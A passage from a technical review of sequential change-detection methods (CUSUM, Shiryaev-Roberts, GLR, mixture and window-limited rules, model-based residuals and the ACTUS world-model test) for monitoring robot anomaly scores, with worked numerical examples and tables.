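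The alarms also did harm, because each one made the correction model adapt faster and discard some of what it had learned. In one episode on the weather stream, this raised the error at a single step to about 12 times what it was without the monitor. With the other two forecasting models, the error at the same step grew so large that all six runs counted as diverged.

The 135 runs reuse five streams, none of them from robots, so the runs aren't independent and their alarm counts don't predict how often a manipulation monitor would fail. Both suspected mechanisms do exist in robotics, though. The successive action plans that Sentinel compares overlap, and a policy that learns during deployment changes the scores its monitor receives. Han and Qu's pair of controls is also easy to copy. An engineer can run the monitor on normal recordings in their original order and again with the scores shuffled.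 If it raises alarms only in the original order, the scores depend on their order and the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Baselines that follow the task

The usual way to handle task phases is to subtract a different normal average at each point in the task. Functional conformal bands do this by time step. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) also uses a time-varying threshold, for signals such as how widely a robot's recent actions vary. Its results suggest that context matters. A classifier that saw one signal at one moment had an average accuracy of 65 to 75%, depending on the signal, with failures and successes weighted equally. A recurrent network that also used the signal's history reached 72 to 77%.

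A baseline tied to the clock can cause false alarms when the robot runs late. If the grasp that normally raises the score to 1 for two seconds starts two seconds late, the baseline is high while the arm is still reaching and low throughout the grasp. The corrected scores then average 1 for 20 steps during the grasp, and most successful grasps with this delay set off the alarm. A one-second delay raises the sum by only about 5, which usually leaves it below a threshold of 8.

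The baseline can be tied to the phase itself, for instance to whether the gripper has closed. This avoids the problem but can hide a stall, because a robot that keeps hovering over a cup remains in the reaching phase, where its scores may look normal. Yang and colleagues call this failure a freeze and detect it from a sharp drop in the variety of the robot's actions. A time limit on each phase would also catch it.

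Separate baselines need more data than one might expect. An error of 0.1 in the normal average is enough to cut the ARL to a quarter, as the table of offsets shows. If the 20 scores in a grasp were independent, 5 rollouts would be enough to estimate the average with a standard error of 0.1. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.9, the same precision takes about 55 rollouts.

The theory exactly covers the varying baseline of a robot that repeats the same motion all day. *Quickest Detection Of Deviations From Periodic Statistical Behavior* (2018) assumes independent scores whose density repeats every T steps, with densities f₁ to f_T before the change and g₁ to g_T after it. At each step, its Periodic-CUSUM adds the log-likelihood ratio for the current position in the cycle to its running statistic. It keeps ordinary CUSUM's false-alarm guarantee and its near-optimal delay when the ARL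 is long.

However, a periodic model works only if the actual cycle length matches T. On a packing line with a six-second cycle, T is 60 scores. If the cycles actually take 6.1 seconds, the model slips by one score per cycle, and after three minutes it compares each score with the opposite side of the cycle. To stay aligned, the monitor needs a signal that marks the start of each cycle. Periodic models also don't account for dependence between neighboring frames.

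### Conditioning on the previous observation

Dependence stops being a problem if the monitor asks how surprising each score is given the one before it. For AR(1) scores whose level shifts while r stays the same, Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, show that the likelihood ratio depends only on the residual

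xₙ − r xₙ₋₁

These residuals are independent, so both rules work on them as they do on independent scores. More generally, a correct conditional likelihood ratio averages 1 given the past, so the Shiryaev–Roberts guarantee holds however strongly the scores depend on earlier ones.

Conditioning corrects the false-alarm rate but recovers little detection speed, because correlated scores contain less information about a lasting shift in their level. In the running example with r = 0.5, a rise of 1 in the score raises the average residual by only 0.5, while the residual's standard deviation is 0.87. The divergence is 0.167 nats per score, a third of the value for independent scores. With an ARL of 19,100, detection takes about 42 scores, the same as with the raised threshold.

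The first score after a sudden jump is an exception. The score before it was still normal, so the residual shows the whole rise. At r = 0.9, that single residual carries 2.6 nats, as much as the next hundred together. A CUSUM designed for the small shift that remains in later residuals collects only about 0.5 of those 2.6 nats. Han and Tsung study changes of this kind, which vary over time before settling, and note that they are frequent in autocorrelated and feedback-controlled processes, which include robot arms under feedback control.

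Conditioning helps more when the dependence itself changes. For example, a controller that becomes sluggish can make deviations last longer even though they still average zero. In Polunchenko and Raghavan's model, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 with unchanged noise provides 0.42 nats per score, almost as much as the shift in the original running example. In their simulations, CUSUM was slightly faster than Shiryaev–Roberts in every setting. They also found that when the level and the correlation change together, the change is hardest to detect at a particular value of the new correlation. An engineer who tests a monitor only with the correlation held fixed can therefore overestimate how well it detects changes.

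The residuals are independent only if the model is correct, and the engineer has to estimate its parameters. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) estimates them from a period known to contain no change, then sets the threshold by simulation. Each simulated run re-estimates the parameters from a simulated training period as long as the real one, so the threshold accounts for estimation error, though not for training data collected in an unrepresentative room.

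An AR(1) model describes one number, but a robot's state has many. In conditional score learning, Chen and colleagues train a network on pairs of consecutive observations to learn how the log-density of the second varies given the first. The method assumes a Markov process, in which the next observation depends on the past only through the current one. It caps each CUSUM increment at some number M to limit the influence of extreme values. They prove that the ARL grows exponentially with the threshold, at a rate that depends on how quickly the influence of past observations fades.

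That rate is hard to know, and it affects the bound through a constant μ, which is larger for processes that forget slowly. Chen and colleagues call the quantities that determine μ "generally unknown" and set it by hand to 2.05M in their simulation, but their definition makes μ at least 4M for any process. With their values of M = 600 and an average normal increment of −513, correcting μ would raise the threshold required for an ARL of 36,000 from about 9,000 to at least 32,000. Since no increment can exceed 600, detection would take at least 53 steps instead of 15. The method may still work well, since the simulated false-alarm times stayed above the plotted curve, but that curve is not the proven guarantee.

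The Markov assumption is also questionable for the recordings of human movement, because each observation is a single frame of joint angles and does not show which way a limb is moving. A robot monitor could include velocities and the commanded action in each observation, and would then be modelling the robot's dynamics.

### Designing for the worst normal conditions

If normal conditions vary in ways nobody can model, the engineer can specify a range and design for its worst case. Liang and Veeravalli (2021), in *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection*, describe a set of possible normal distributions, a set of possible post-change distributions, and a "least favorable" pair with one member from each. The pair has to meet two conditions:

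1. Under every distribution in the normal set, the pair's likelihood ratio averages at most 1.
2. Under every distribution in the post-change set, its logarithm averages at least as much as it does under the pair's own post-change distribution.

CUSUM with this likelihood ratio then has an ARL of at least e^h if the scores are independent and the normal distribution stays within its set, even if that distribution changes at every step. The proof is the same as for Shiryaev–Roberts, except that the expected likelihood ratio under normal behaviour is at most 1 instead of exactly 1.

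In the running example, suppose the normal average can vary from room to room or minute to minute but never exceeds 0.25, while a harmful change raises it to at least 1. The least favorable pair has averages of 0.25 and 1, so k becomes their midpoint, 0.625. To keep the ARL at 19,100 in the worst room, the threshold for the sum must rise to about 10.3, and detecting a score average of 1 takes 27 scores instead of 16. If the normal average can reach 0.5, detection takes 54 scores. The delay grows with the inverse square of the gap between the sets of normal and harmful averages, and no such monitor exists once the sets meet.

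Designing the monitor for the worst room, where the normal average is 0.25, makes it slower than necessary to detect changes in the other rooms. Where the normal average is 0, its ARL is about 2.1 million scores, or 59 hours, far longer than required.

Measuring the baseline at the start of each session may take less effort. Ten seconds of scores estimate it with a standard error of 0.1 if the scores are independent, and the same precision takes 30 seconds if they are correlated at r = 0.5. But if the camera is already out of place when the session begins, the fault becomes part of the baseline.

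Finding a least favorable pair is much harder for images than for averages. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (Moushegian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives ways to estimate one when the designer knows only the slopes of the log densities, but the normal and post-change sets still must not overlap. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) assumes that a least favorable distribution exists. Much of this theory also allows for uncertainty about the process after the change, whereas a robot monitor needs to allow for uncertainty about the process before it. For example, *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) describes tests that are exactly optimal for a broad class of unknown, time-varying post-change processes, but these tests assume that the designer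 knows the pre-change process.

### What a rolling baseline absorbs

A rolling baseline compares each score with the average of recent ones. This lets it adapt to a new room or a slow drift without a model of either, but it also adapts to damage that develops slowly and so can miss it.

Suppose gripper pad wear raises the average score by one standard deviation per hour. The monitor uses an alarm threshold of h = 11.81, which normally gives one false alarm a day. With a fixed baseline, Siegmund's approximation puts the median alarm time at about 17 minutes, when the average has risen by 0.28 standard deviations. By 24 minutes, the alarm has gone off in 99% of runs.

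Now suppose the monitor subtracts the average of the previous 600 scores, a window of one minute. The middle of the window is half a minute old, so the baseline lags by 0.008 standard deviations. The corrected scores look normal, and alarms come about every 20 hours instead of every 24. After three hours, the uncorrected scores are three standard deviations above their original level and the gripper may be dropping every cup, but an alarm is no more likely than in the first few minutes.

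CUSUM would detect the wear with a longer window. If the window were one hour, the baseline would eventually lag by 0.5, and CUSUM would raise the alarm within about 170 scores on average. In general, if normal behavior drifts by β per score, a baseline with a window of m scores lags by about βm/2. The choice of m therefore determines how fast normal behavior can drift before the monitor raises an alarm.

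A short window can also hide a sudden change, because the correction removes it before the sum reaches the threshold. After a jump of 1, the average corrected score starts at 1 and shrinks to zero over the m scores in the window. With k = 0.5, the sum rises only during the first half of the window, by m/8 on average. For a window of 60 scores, that rise is 7.5, well below the threshold of 11.81, so the monitor would miss most such jumps. For a window of 600, it is 75, well above the threshold.

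Han and Qu's weather stream shows the same effect in real data. Errors had been high for some time before the worst event, so the window of 250 recent errors was already full of large ones. That event produced an error of about 115,000, where typical errors were below 1, yet its p-value was no lower than 0.011.

Gradual changes take longer to detect than sudden ones, even with a fixed baseline. In Deketelaere's simulations with an ARL of 200, CUSUM took an average of 7.4 scores to detect a sudden rise of 1 and 21.4 to detect one that built up evenly over 30 scores.

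### Whether a gradual change should count as normal

Two robots' scores can rise by the same amount over an afternoon for different reasons. One robot works beside a window as the light fades, and its success rate stays the same. The other has dust building up on its camera and has begun to miss grasps. If the two streams of scores have the same distribution, a stopping rule that uses only the scores is equally likely to raise an alarm for either robot. Adjusting the rule to prevent alarms from the fading light would also prevent alarms from the dust.

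Zhu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *RoS-Guard*, express this limit algebraically for linear systems. Their observations are x = Hθ + noise, where H is a matrix and the state θ can take any value at any time. If a fault adds a vector that some value of θ could also have produced, no method can detect it from the data. Only the part of the fault at right angles to every vector of the form Hθ is detectable.

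The more kinds of normal variation a monitor tolerates, the fewer combinations of scores it can use to detect faults. Suppose a robot has two cameras, and changes in lighting can raise both anomaly scores equally, by any amount. The monitor then cannot detect a fault that also raises both equally. It can still detect a fault that raises only one score by 1, using the difference between the two scores. However, if each score has independent noise of variance 1, the divergence between faulty and normal behaviour falls from 0.5 nats to 0.25, so detection takes about twice as long.

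An engineer needs information beyond the scores to decide which drifts are acceptable, such as success rates, maintenance records or an inspection of the gripper. If the policy keeps learning, the engineer can test each new version on a fixed set of tasks and collect a new baseline only if it still succeeds. Between updates, a rolling baseline can detect sudden changes, while a fixed one limits how much total drift can go unnoticed. If drift from the fixed baseline triggers an alarm, someone should check whether the robot still does its job. If it does, the engineer can justifiably move the baseline.

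## When behaviour after the change is unknown or keeps changing

An engineer can record normal operation for days but usually can't record a fault before it happens, and even a familiar fault varies. Halme, Poor and Koivunen (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions*, point out that the post-change distribution depends on the event that caused the change, and that one event can produce signals of different strength at different sensors. On a robot, a light cup slipping in the gripper might raise the anomaly score by half a standard deviation and a heavy one by two. The slip may also get worse over time, while an arm that blocks the camera soon moves away.

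### Tuning for the wrong shift

The next table shows how much a wrong guess delays detection in the running example. It gives the average number of scores until detection, calculated using Siegmund's approximation, with every threshold set for one false alarm an hour.

| Real shift | CUSUM tuned for 0.5 | CUSUM tuned for 1 | CUSUM tuned for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.3 | 96.0 | 523 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 17.6 | 31.3 |
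| 2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 5.1 |

If the engineer tunes a CUSUM for a shift of 1 and the real shift is 0.5, detection takes 9.6 seconds, compared with 5.9 for a correctly tuned CUSUM. If the real shift is 2, the mistuning adds only about a tenth of a second.

Guessing the shift too low is safer than guessing it too high because it wastes a smaller fraction of the evidence. As with any imperfect score, the information rate is the divergence minus a loss. For a CUSUM tuned for a shift of a when the real shift is δ, the rate is δ²/2 − (δ − a)²/2 nats per score. With a = 1, the monitor loses all of the 0.125 nats available from a shift of 0.5, but only a quarter of the 2 nats available from a shift of 2.

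An engineer can also run all three CUSUMs at once, each set to give one false alarm every three hours, so that together they give at most about one an hour. The average detection times are then no more than 68, 20 and 5.6 scores for the three shifts, close to the best figure in each row. This works well when only the size of the shift is unknown, but if ten features can each shift by any of five amounts, covering every combination would take almost ten million CUSUMs.

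### Estimating the change from every starting point

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) uses the data to choose the shift. Lubenia and Banerjee name it as one of three main approaches to an unknown post-change distribution, along with mixtures and least favorable distributions. When a score arrives, the monitor does the following:

1. For every possible starting step, find the shift that makes the scores since then most likely.
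2. Compute the log-likelihood ratio of those scores for that shift.
3. Compare the largest of these values with the threshold.

For normal scores with variance 1, the best-fitting shift is the average score. If m scores add up to S, their log-likelihood ratio is S²/(2m).

In the earlier stream of ten scores, the four scores after the change average 1.275 and give a GLR statistic of 3.25 nats, slightly more than the 3.1 nats of CUSUM. But the isolated spike of 2.6 gives 3.38 nats, compared with only 2.1 for CUSUM, because the GLR fits the size of the shift to the data, and here the best fit is exactly 2.6. This fitting also raises the statistic for chance fluctuations, so the threshold has to be higher.

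The fit also invalidates the proof that the ARL is at least e^h, because the fitted ratio no longer averages 1 in nominal conditions. For one score x, the ratio is exp(x²/2), which has an infinite nominal average. Guarantees for the GLR are usually asymptotic instead. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) shows that the ARL is at least a constant times e^h divided by a power of h, but only in the limit of high thresholds. The engineer therefore has to use simulation to check the ARL at the monitor's actual threshold.

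In return, the GLR adapts to the change. Lorden, who proposed it, proved that for a broad class of distributions with one unknown parameter, its delay approaches the log(ARL)/D limit whatever the parameter's true value.

Each new score changes the estimate for every possible starting step, so the statistic can no longer be updated with the simple CUSUM recursion and requires much more computation. After an hour at ten scores a second, there are 36,000 starting steps to reconsider. Practical versions consider only the latest w steps, but w must be at least log(ARL)/D for the smallest shift of interest. With one false alarm an hour and a shift of 0.5, that is 84 scores. Xie and colleagues estimate around w² operations per score, or about 7,000 here, because each estimate uses a different block of scores. Running sums greatly reduce this work when estimating the mean of normally distributed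 scores, and Halme and colleagues mention shortcuts for a few other cases.

A window that is too short slows detection. In Xie and colleagues' simulations of a shift of 1, a window of 30 scores worked well, but a window of 10 made the delay much longer.

The formula for normally distributed data can also be used when the data after the change are not normally distributed. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (2025) applies it to any post-change distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and generalizes the Shiryaev–Roberts rule in the same way.

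### Averaging over possible changes

A mixture rule gives each possible shift a weight before monitoring begins, then averages the likelihood ratios with those weights instead of picking the best fit. Each ratio has a mean of 1 under nominal behaviour, so the average does too, and the exact guarantee of an ARL of at least e^h still holds.

If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the averaged ratio for m scores that add up to S is

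exp(S²/(2(m + 1))) / √(m + 1)

In the ten-score stream, the four scores after the real change now give 1.8 nats, more than the 1.3 from the spike. The square root accounts for part of the evidence lost by not knowing the shift. It subtracts 0.8 nats after four scores and 1.5 after twenty.

For a short list of shifts, the monitor can easily compute the mixture by running one Shiryaev–Roberts recursion per shift and averaging the results. With three equal weights, the average is at least a third of the statistic for the correct shift, so the mixture needs at most log 3, or about 1.1, extra nats of evidence to reach the same threshold. A continuous range of shifts generally has no such recursion, so the monitor must again recompute the evidence for every starting step in a window.

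### Estimating the change from recent scores

The window-limited CUSUM of Xie and colleagues avoids the list of starting steps altogether:

1. Estimate the shift from the last w scores, leaving out the new one.
2. Compute the log-likelihood ratio of the new score for that estimate.
3. Add it to the CUSUM total, resetting to zero as usual.
4. Move the window forward by one score.

This example uses a window of three scores and assumes that any real shift is at least 0.5. At step 10 of the stream, the previous three scores average 1.3, so the new score of 1.2 adds 1.3 × 1.2 − 1.3²/2, or 0.7 nats, bringing the total to 2.7. The spike at step 3 added only 1.2 nats because the shift was estimated from the ordinary scores before it.

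Leaving out the new score also preserves the false-alarm guarantee. An estimate based only on earlier scores defines an ordinary density for the next score, so the likelihood ratio still averages 1, and the ARL is at least e^h for any window length. Halme and colleagues extend this result to any prediction that uses only past data, whether it comes from an average or a neural network. By the same argument as for Shiryaev–Roberts, the chance of a false alarm within t steps is at most t/e^h. These guarantees assume that the engineer knows the nominal distribution.

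The estimate is noisy, however. In the running example its variance is 1/w, which reduces the average gain by 1/(2w) nats per score once the window contains only post-change data. With a window of five scores, the monitor gains 0.4 nats per score instead of 0.5. With K unknown averages the reduction is K/(2w), so if a total shift of 1 is spread over ten features, the window must contain more than ten scores for the sum to rise on average.

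A longer window gives better estimates but takes longer to fill with post-change data. Xie and colleagues show that the best length grows like √log(ARL), far more slowly than the length of a GLR window. For one false alarm an hour, their formula gives a window of about 5 scores for a shift of 1 and 18 for a shift of 0.5. Ignoring threshold overshoot, their upper bound on the delay for a shift of 1 is about 32 scores, compared with 21 from log(ARL)/D.

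| Rule | Scores stored, for a shift of 0.5 | Work per new score | ARL at threshold h |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a fixed shift | None | Constant | At least e^h |
| GLR with a window | At least 84 | Up to about w² | Asymptotic bound only |
| Mixture over a short list | None | One update per shift | At least e^h |
| Window-limited CUSUM | About 18 | About w | At least e^h |

None of these rules is always the fastest. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, the GLR detected a shift of 1 sooner than the window-limited CUSUM but was clearly slower for a shift of 0.3. For the 0.3 shift, a plain CUSUM tuned for the smallest possible shift, 0.1, was also slower than the window-limited CUSUM at long ARLs.

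The best window length depends on the unknown shift, so Xie and colleagues also run every length from 1 to W in parallel. This lowers the guaranteed ARL to e^h/W. With W = 15, the threshold must rise by 2.7 nats to keep the original guarantee. Even so, this version did nearly as well as the best single window in their simulations.

Halme and colleagues instead blend the predictions from windows of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 scores, giving more weight to those that have recently predicted well. Short windows get the most weight just after a change, and long ones do later. The ARL guarantee remains e^h. In simulations with 5 and 100 data streams, the blend detected changes sooner than separate windows running in parallel, provided that it adjusted how quickly the weights could change.

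They also widen each prediction to allow for error in the estimate. In the running example, with a window of one score, a prediction that treats the estimate as exact gains nothing on average. Raising the prediction's variance from 1 to 2 increases the average gain to 0.15 nats per score.

### Changes that grow

Suppose an object starts to slip and the average score rises by 0.1 with every new score. The first post-change score carries 0.005 nats of evidence on average, the tenth 0.5 and the twentieth 2. Dividing log(ARL) by a constant rate makes no sense here. Liang and colleagues add up the expected evidence instead. If g(n) is the total after n scores, the shortest possible delay at long ARLs is approximately the n at which

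g(n) = log(ARL)

For the slipping object, the total takes 18 scores to reach 10.5 nats, the threshold for one false alarm an hour, and 20 scores to reach 13.7 nats, the threshold for one a day. The stricter target therefore adds two scores, compared with six for a constant shift of 1.

CUSUM's usual recursion doesn't work when behaviour keeps changing after a slip begins, even if the engineer knows exactly how the change develops. The expected value of the newest score depends on how long ago the slip began, so the likelihood ratio for each possible start time is multiplied by a different factor. A start time whose ratio has dropped below another's can later have the highest ratio again.

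Liang and colleagues show this with three scores, 1, 0 and 10. The nominal mean is 1, and after a change the mean is 1, then 2.7, then 7.4, and so on. After two scores, the log-likelihood ratio is 0 for a change at step 2 and −3.2 for a change at step 1. After the third score, the ratios are 14.0 and 33.9. A monitor that kept only the change point with the higher ratio after two scores would have discarded the change at step 1, which has the higher ratio after three.

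The monitor therefore keeps a list of recent steps at which the change might have started. In theory, this list must go back at least as far as the expected detection delay to make that delay as short as possible. In simulations with exponential growth, a somewhat shorter list made almost no difference, probably because most of the evidence comes from the latest scores.

If the engineer knows how the change develops, the ARL is still at least e^h, by the usual argument. If the monitor has to estimate the speed of the slip, it becomes a GLR procedure and the guarantee is again asymptotic.

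Liang and colleagues applied the GLR version to COVID-19 cases in three American counties, using three unknown parameters to describe the shape of a wave. Monitoring began in mid-June 2021, and the statistic stayed near zero until around late July, when it rose steeply past the threshold.

For a steady slip, though, the extra work may not be worthwhile. With the same threshold of 10.5, an ordinary CUSUM tuned for a shift of 1 would need about 19 scores to raise an alarm, only one more than the limit, if every score equaled its average. If the slip were ten times slower, the CUSUM would need about 95 scores, compared with the limit of 86.

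Some changes develop in stages, as when a grip loosens, the object slides and then it falls. In *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics*, Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli (2017) analyze versions of CUSUM for such changes that can be computed recursively without knowing how long each stage lasts. They prove that their detection delays are asymptotically optimal as the ARL and the stage lengths grow.

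### Changes that vanish

If someone's arm blocks the camera for one second in the running example, the monitor receives ten scores with an average of 1 before the scores return to normal. The CUSUM statistic rises to about 5 nats, below the threshold of 8.63 for one false alarm an hour. It then falls by 0.5 nats per score, returning to about zero a second after the arm moves away. The chance of an alarm during the occlusion is only about 13%. This low chance is desirable if the robot carries on unharmed, but not if it closed its gripper in the wrong place while the camera was blocked.

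A change can also fade. If the average score jumps to 1 and then halves every second, all the scores after the change together supply only 3.9 nats on average, so waiting longer doesn't help.

Liang and colleagues find that detection with a low false-alarm rate remains possible if the evidence per score fades more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of scores since the change. If it fades exactly as 1/n, the total evidence keeps growing, but very slowly. For a shift that starts at 1 and shrinks like 1/√n, the total would take more than two years to reach 10.5 nats at ten scores a second.

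For brief changes, minimizing average detection delay is the wrong goal, because an alarm after the change has ended may be no better than a miss. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021), motivated by radar and sonar, instead maximizes the probability of detection within a window while limiting the probability of a false alarm over a period of time.

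In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) also maximize the chance of an alarm within a fixed number of scores, but limit false alarms through the ARL. For deadlines longer than one score, they use a Shiryaev–Roberts sum that includes only changes recent enough to detect in time. For a deadline of two scores, this sum is Lₙ(1 + Lₙ₋₁), and its alarm threshold varies with the latest likelihood ratio. This rule is exactly optimal for an average over possible change times.

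Their simulations include the running example's shift with a two-score deadline. The figures give the lowest detection probability among five possible change times, at an ARL of about 100:

| Rule | Probability of an alarm in time |
|---|---|
| Truncated Shiryaev–Roberts | 19.2% |
| Threshold on single scores | 17.6% |
| CUSUM | 9.9% |
| Ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts | 2.3% |

CUSUM and ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts do badly because their statistics have to build up from zero when the change comes early. At an ARL of about 20, CUSUM is close to the truncated rule, with 43.2% against 45.5%.

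Even the best rule misses four in five changes at the longer ARL because two scores contain too little evidence. Tajer and Heydari prove that reliable detection is possible at long ARLs when the deadline exceeds log(ARL)/D by a fixed proportion. For one false alarm an hour and a shift of 1, log(ARL)/D is 2.1 seconds, twice as long as the occlusion.

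## Monitors that compare the robot with a model of its dynamics

A gripper that moves two centimetres to the left is behaving normally if the policy commanded that movement, but not if the policy commanded a movement to the right. A score computed from the gripper's position alone is the same in both cases. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the command, so its prediction differs between the two. The monitor accumulates the residual, the difference between the predicted and actual observations. Using the residual also removes much of the normal variation between task phases, since a good model predicts both a reach and a grasp.

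### Residuals from a correct model

The classical source of residuals is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of a system's state, such as the position and velocity of an arm. At each step it does the following:

1. Predict the next measurement from the current estimate and the command.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual measurement. Engineers call this residual the innovation.
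3. Move the estimate part of the way toward the measurement.

If the system is linear, the noise is normally distributed and the model is exactly right, the innovations are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a known variance. Dividing them by their standard deviation gives the nominal scores of the running example, so the earlier results on false alarms apply unchanged, however strongly the raw measurements depend on each other. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) applies CUSUM to such residuals and derives settings that give a chosen false-alarm rate. It also calculates how far an attacker could push the system while keeping CUSUM just below its threshold.

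A fault can be almost undetectable even when the model is correct. Suppose the state wanders at random and the filter corrects its estimate by half of each innovation. A sensor then starts to read too high by one standard deviation of the innovations. The mean innovation is 1 standard deviation at first, then 0.5, then 0.25, because the estimate moves toward the false reading. Together, the innovations provide only 0.67 nats of evidence, far below the 10.5 nats needed to limit false alarms to one an hour. A different stopping rule wouldn't help, because a sensor offset and a real movement produce nearly the same measurements.

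*On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) identifies several cases where the Kalman filter is not the best source of residuals. The filter is designed to minimize prediction error rather than to achieve a high detection rate with few false alarms.

### What a learned model does to the guarantees

The false-alarm proofs for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts require the likelihood ratio to average 1 under nominal conditions, given the past. A ratio computed from a neural network trained on recordings of a robot will not meet this requirement exactly.

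Suppose the scores in the running example are standardized residuals, and the model's predictions are too low by b standard deviations during normal operation. The likelihood ratio then averages e^b instead of 1, and the excess compounds at every step. With b = 0.01, the expected value of the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic after 200 steps of normal operation is 642 instead of 200. For a threshold of 4,000, this raises the bound on the probability of a false alarm in a 200-step episode from 5% to 16%. With b = 0.1, the expected value is about 5 billion, so the bound is far above 100% and therefore useless.

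The actual false-alarm rate worsens more slowly than the bound. At a threshold of 8, an offset of 0.1 cuts CUSUM's ARL to about a quarter, as the table of offsets showed. The ARL also falls if the residuals vary more than the model predicts. If they vary by 10% more, Siegmund's approximation gives an ARL of 8,700 steps instead of 36,000, so false alarms come every 15 minutes instead of every hour.

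An error in the model of the fault is less harmful than an error in the model of nominal behaviour. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) analyses CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts when the designer knows the nominal distribution exactly but has the wrong post-change distribution. The false-alarm guarantee still holds and only the detection delay gets worse, as with a classifier trained on the wrong change. With a learned dynamics model, the error is in the nominal distribution, which must be accurate for the guarantee to hold.

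The bias of a learned model also tends to persist. If the network underestimates how far an arm swings in one part of the workspace, it does so every time the arm goes there. The resulting run of high residuals looks much like one caused by a fault.

### Why the total residual can fall after a fault

*ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this problem for robots that no longer carry out commands as given. For example, a slipped joint may rotate every movement, and a weak motor may shorten it. The robots plan with a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts the next list from the robot's actions. The model's weights stay frozen.

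The obvious monitor squares the residuals, divides them by their normal variance and adds them up. Li and colleagues split the expected change in this residual energy after a fault into four parts:

- Model bias: the square of the model's own systematic error, which is present with or without a fault.
- Bias times fault: a product that can be positive or negative.
- Residual scale: a change in the model's ordinary error because the robot now moves differently.
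- Fault: the square of the fault's own effect, which is always positive.

The energy can therefore fall when something breaks. If the model is biased by 2 standard deviations and a fault shifts the residual by 1 standard deviation in the opposite direction, the square of the mean residual drops from 4 to 1. A weak motor can also lower the energy because the robot moves less, and small movements are easier to predict. Subtracting a bias measured on normal data removes the first two parts but not the third.

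The fault's effect is also hard to detect among so many numbers. Suppose the residual has 200 entries and the fault shifts it by one standard deviation in a single direction. Over 20 transitions, the energy normally averages 4,000 with a standard deviation of 89, and the fault raises that average by only 20. An engineer who knew the direction could sum only the residual's component in that direction. The average of that sum would also rise by 20, but its standard deviation is only 4.5.

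### Looking only in directions a fault can produce

ACTUS gets these directions from the world model itself. For each transition, which is one executed block of actions, it does the following:

1. Predict the next observation on the assumption that the robot carried out the command exactly.
2. Calculate how that prediction would move if the robot had carried out a slightly rotated, stretched or shrunken version of the command. Each kind of distortion gives one direction, with four for movements in a plane and six for movements in space.
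3. Measure the residual along these directions, giving less weight to numbers that the model predicts poorly.
4. Add the results over many transitions.

Suppose a slipped joint rotates every command slightly anticlockwise. When the robot tries to move right, the residual points up, and when it tries to move up, the residual points left. Over a square path, the raw residuals cancel, but the projected residuals add up because the directions in step 2 turn with the command. Data collected while the robot stands still provide no evidence about this fault.

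In symbols, let r be the residual, J the matrix whose columns are the directions and Σ the covariance of the model's normal error. Each transition gives a shift score s and an information matrix F:

s = JᵀΣ⁻¹r and F = JᵀΣ⁻¹J

If δ is the list of fault sizes, s averages Fδ, and its covariance is F. Writing S for the sum of the scores and F_total for the sum of the matrices, the test statistic is

Λ = Sᵀ F_total⁻¹ S / κ

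The constant κ, estimated from normal rollouts, allows for scores that vary more than F predicts because the model's error is not pure noise.

How well this statistic separates faulty windows from normal ones depends on the number of fault directions and on one other quantity:

λ = n‖δ‖² / κ

Here n is the number of transitions in the window, and ‖δ‖ is the fault size measured by the average information per transition. Li and colleagues call this the detectability law. With four directions, λ must be about 3.6 for a faulty window to outrank a normal one 75% of the time, and about 14 for 95%. If κ is 1 and ‖δ‖ is 0.5, the window needs about 14 transitions to reach 75% and about 56 to reach 95%. Halving the fault size quadruples the number of transitions needed.

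For continuous monitoring, ACTUS compares all possible starting points for the fault with a generalized likelihood ratio. The predicted delay is the time until the information about the fault, δᵀFδ summed over transitions, reaches κ times the alarm threshold. This is the log(ARL)/D rule for evidence that arrives at a varying rate. If the robot's movements are half as large, a rotation produces half the residual and a quarter of the information, so detection takes about four times as many transitions.

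### The limit set by differences between sessions

Part of the model's error can stay constant for a whole session, for instance because the arm's effective gain differs slightly from day to day. If this error lies along one of the fault directions, it cannot be distinguished from a small fault. Li and colleagues prove that more data from the same session cannot remove this error. As the data grow, λ approaches a ceiling equal to the squared size of the fault divided by the variance between sessions.

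For example, suppose the apparent rotation of the commands has a standard deviation of 3 degrees between normal sessions. If a fault also rotates them by 3 degrees, λ can never exceed 1. A test for rotation alone with a 5% false-alarm probability would then detect the fault at most 17% of the time, even if a thousand robots shared the session. For a fault of 12 degrees, the limit on λ is 16, and the test can detect the fault up to 98% of the time.

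Pooling more rollouts can increase false alarms. The rollouts share the session's error, so it does not average out, and the nominal value of an uncorrected Λ grows in proportion to the number of rollouts. A threshold calibrated on single rollouts is therefore too low for a fleet.

Normal data from the same session remove the ceiling by showing the error in that session. The limit is then how precisely those data measure the error. With 20 normal transitions before the fault, any amount of data after it is worth at most 20 transitions, ignoring variation between episodes. These normal data are available if the fault begins partway through the session, but not if it is present from the start.

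### Tests in simulation and on an arm

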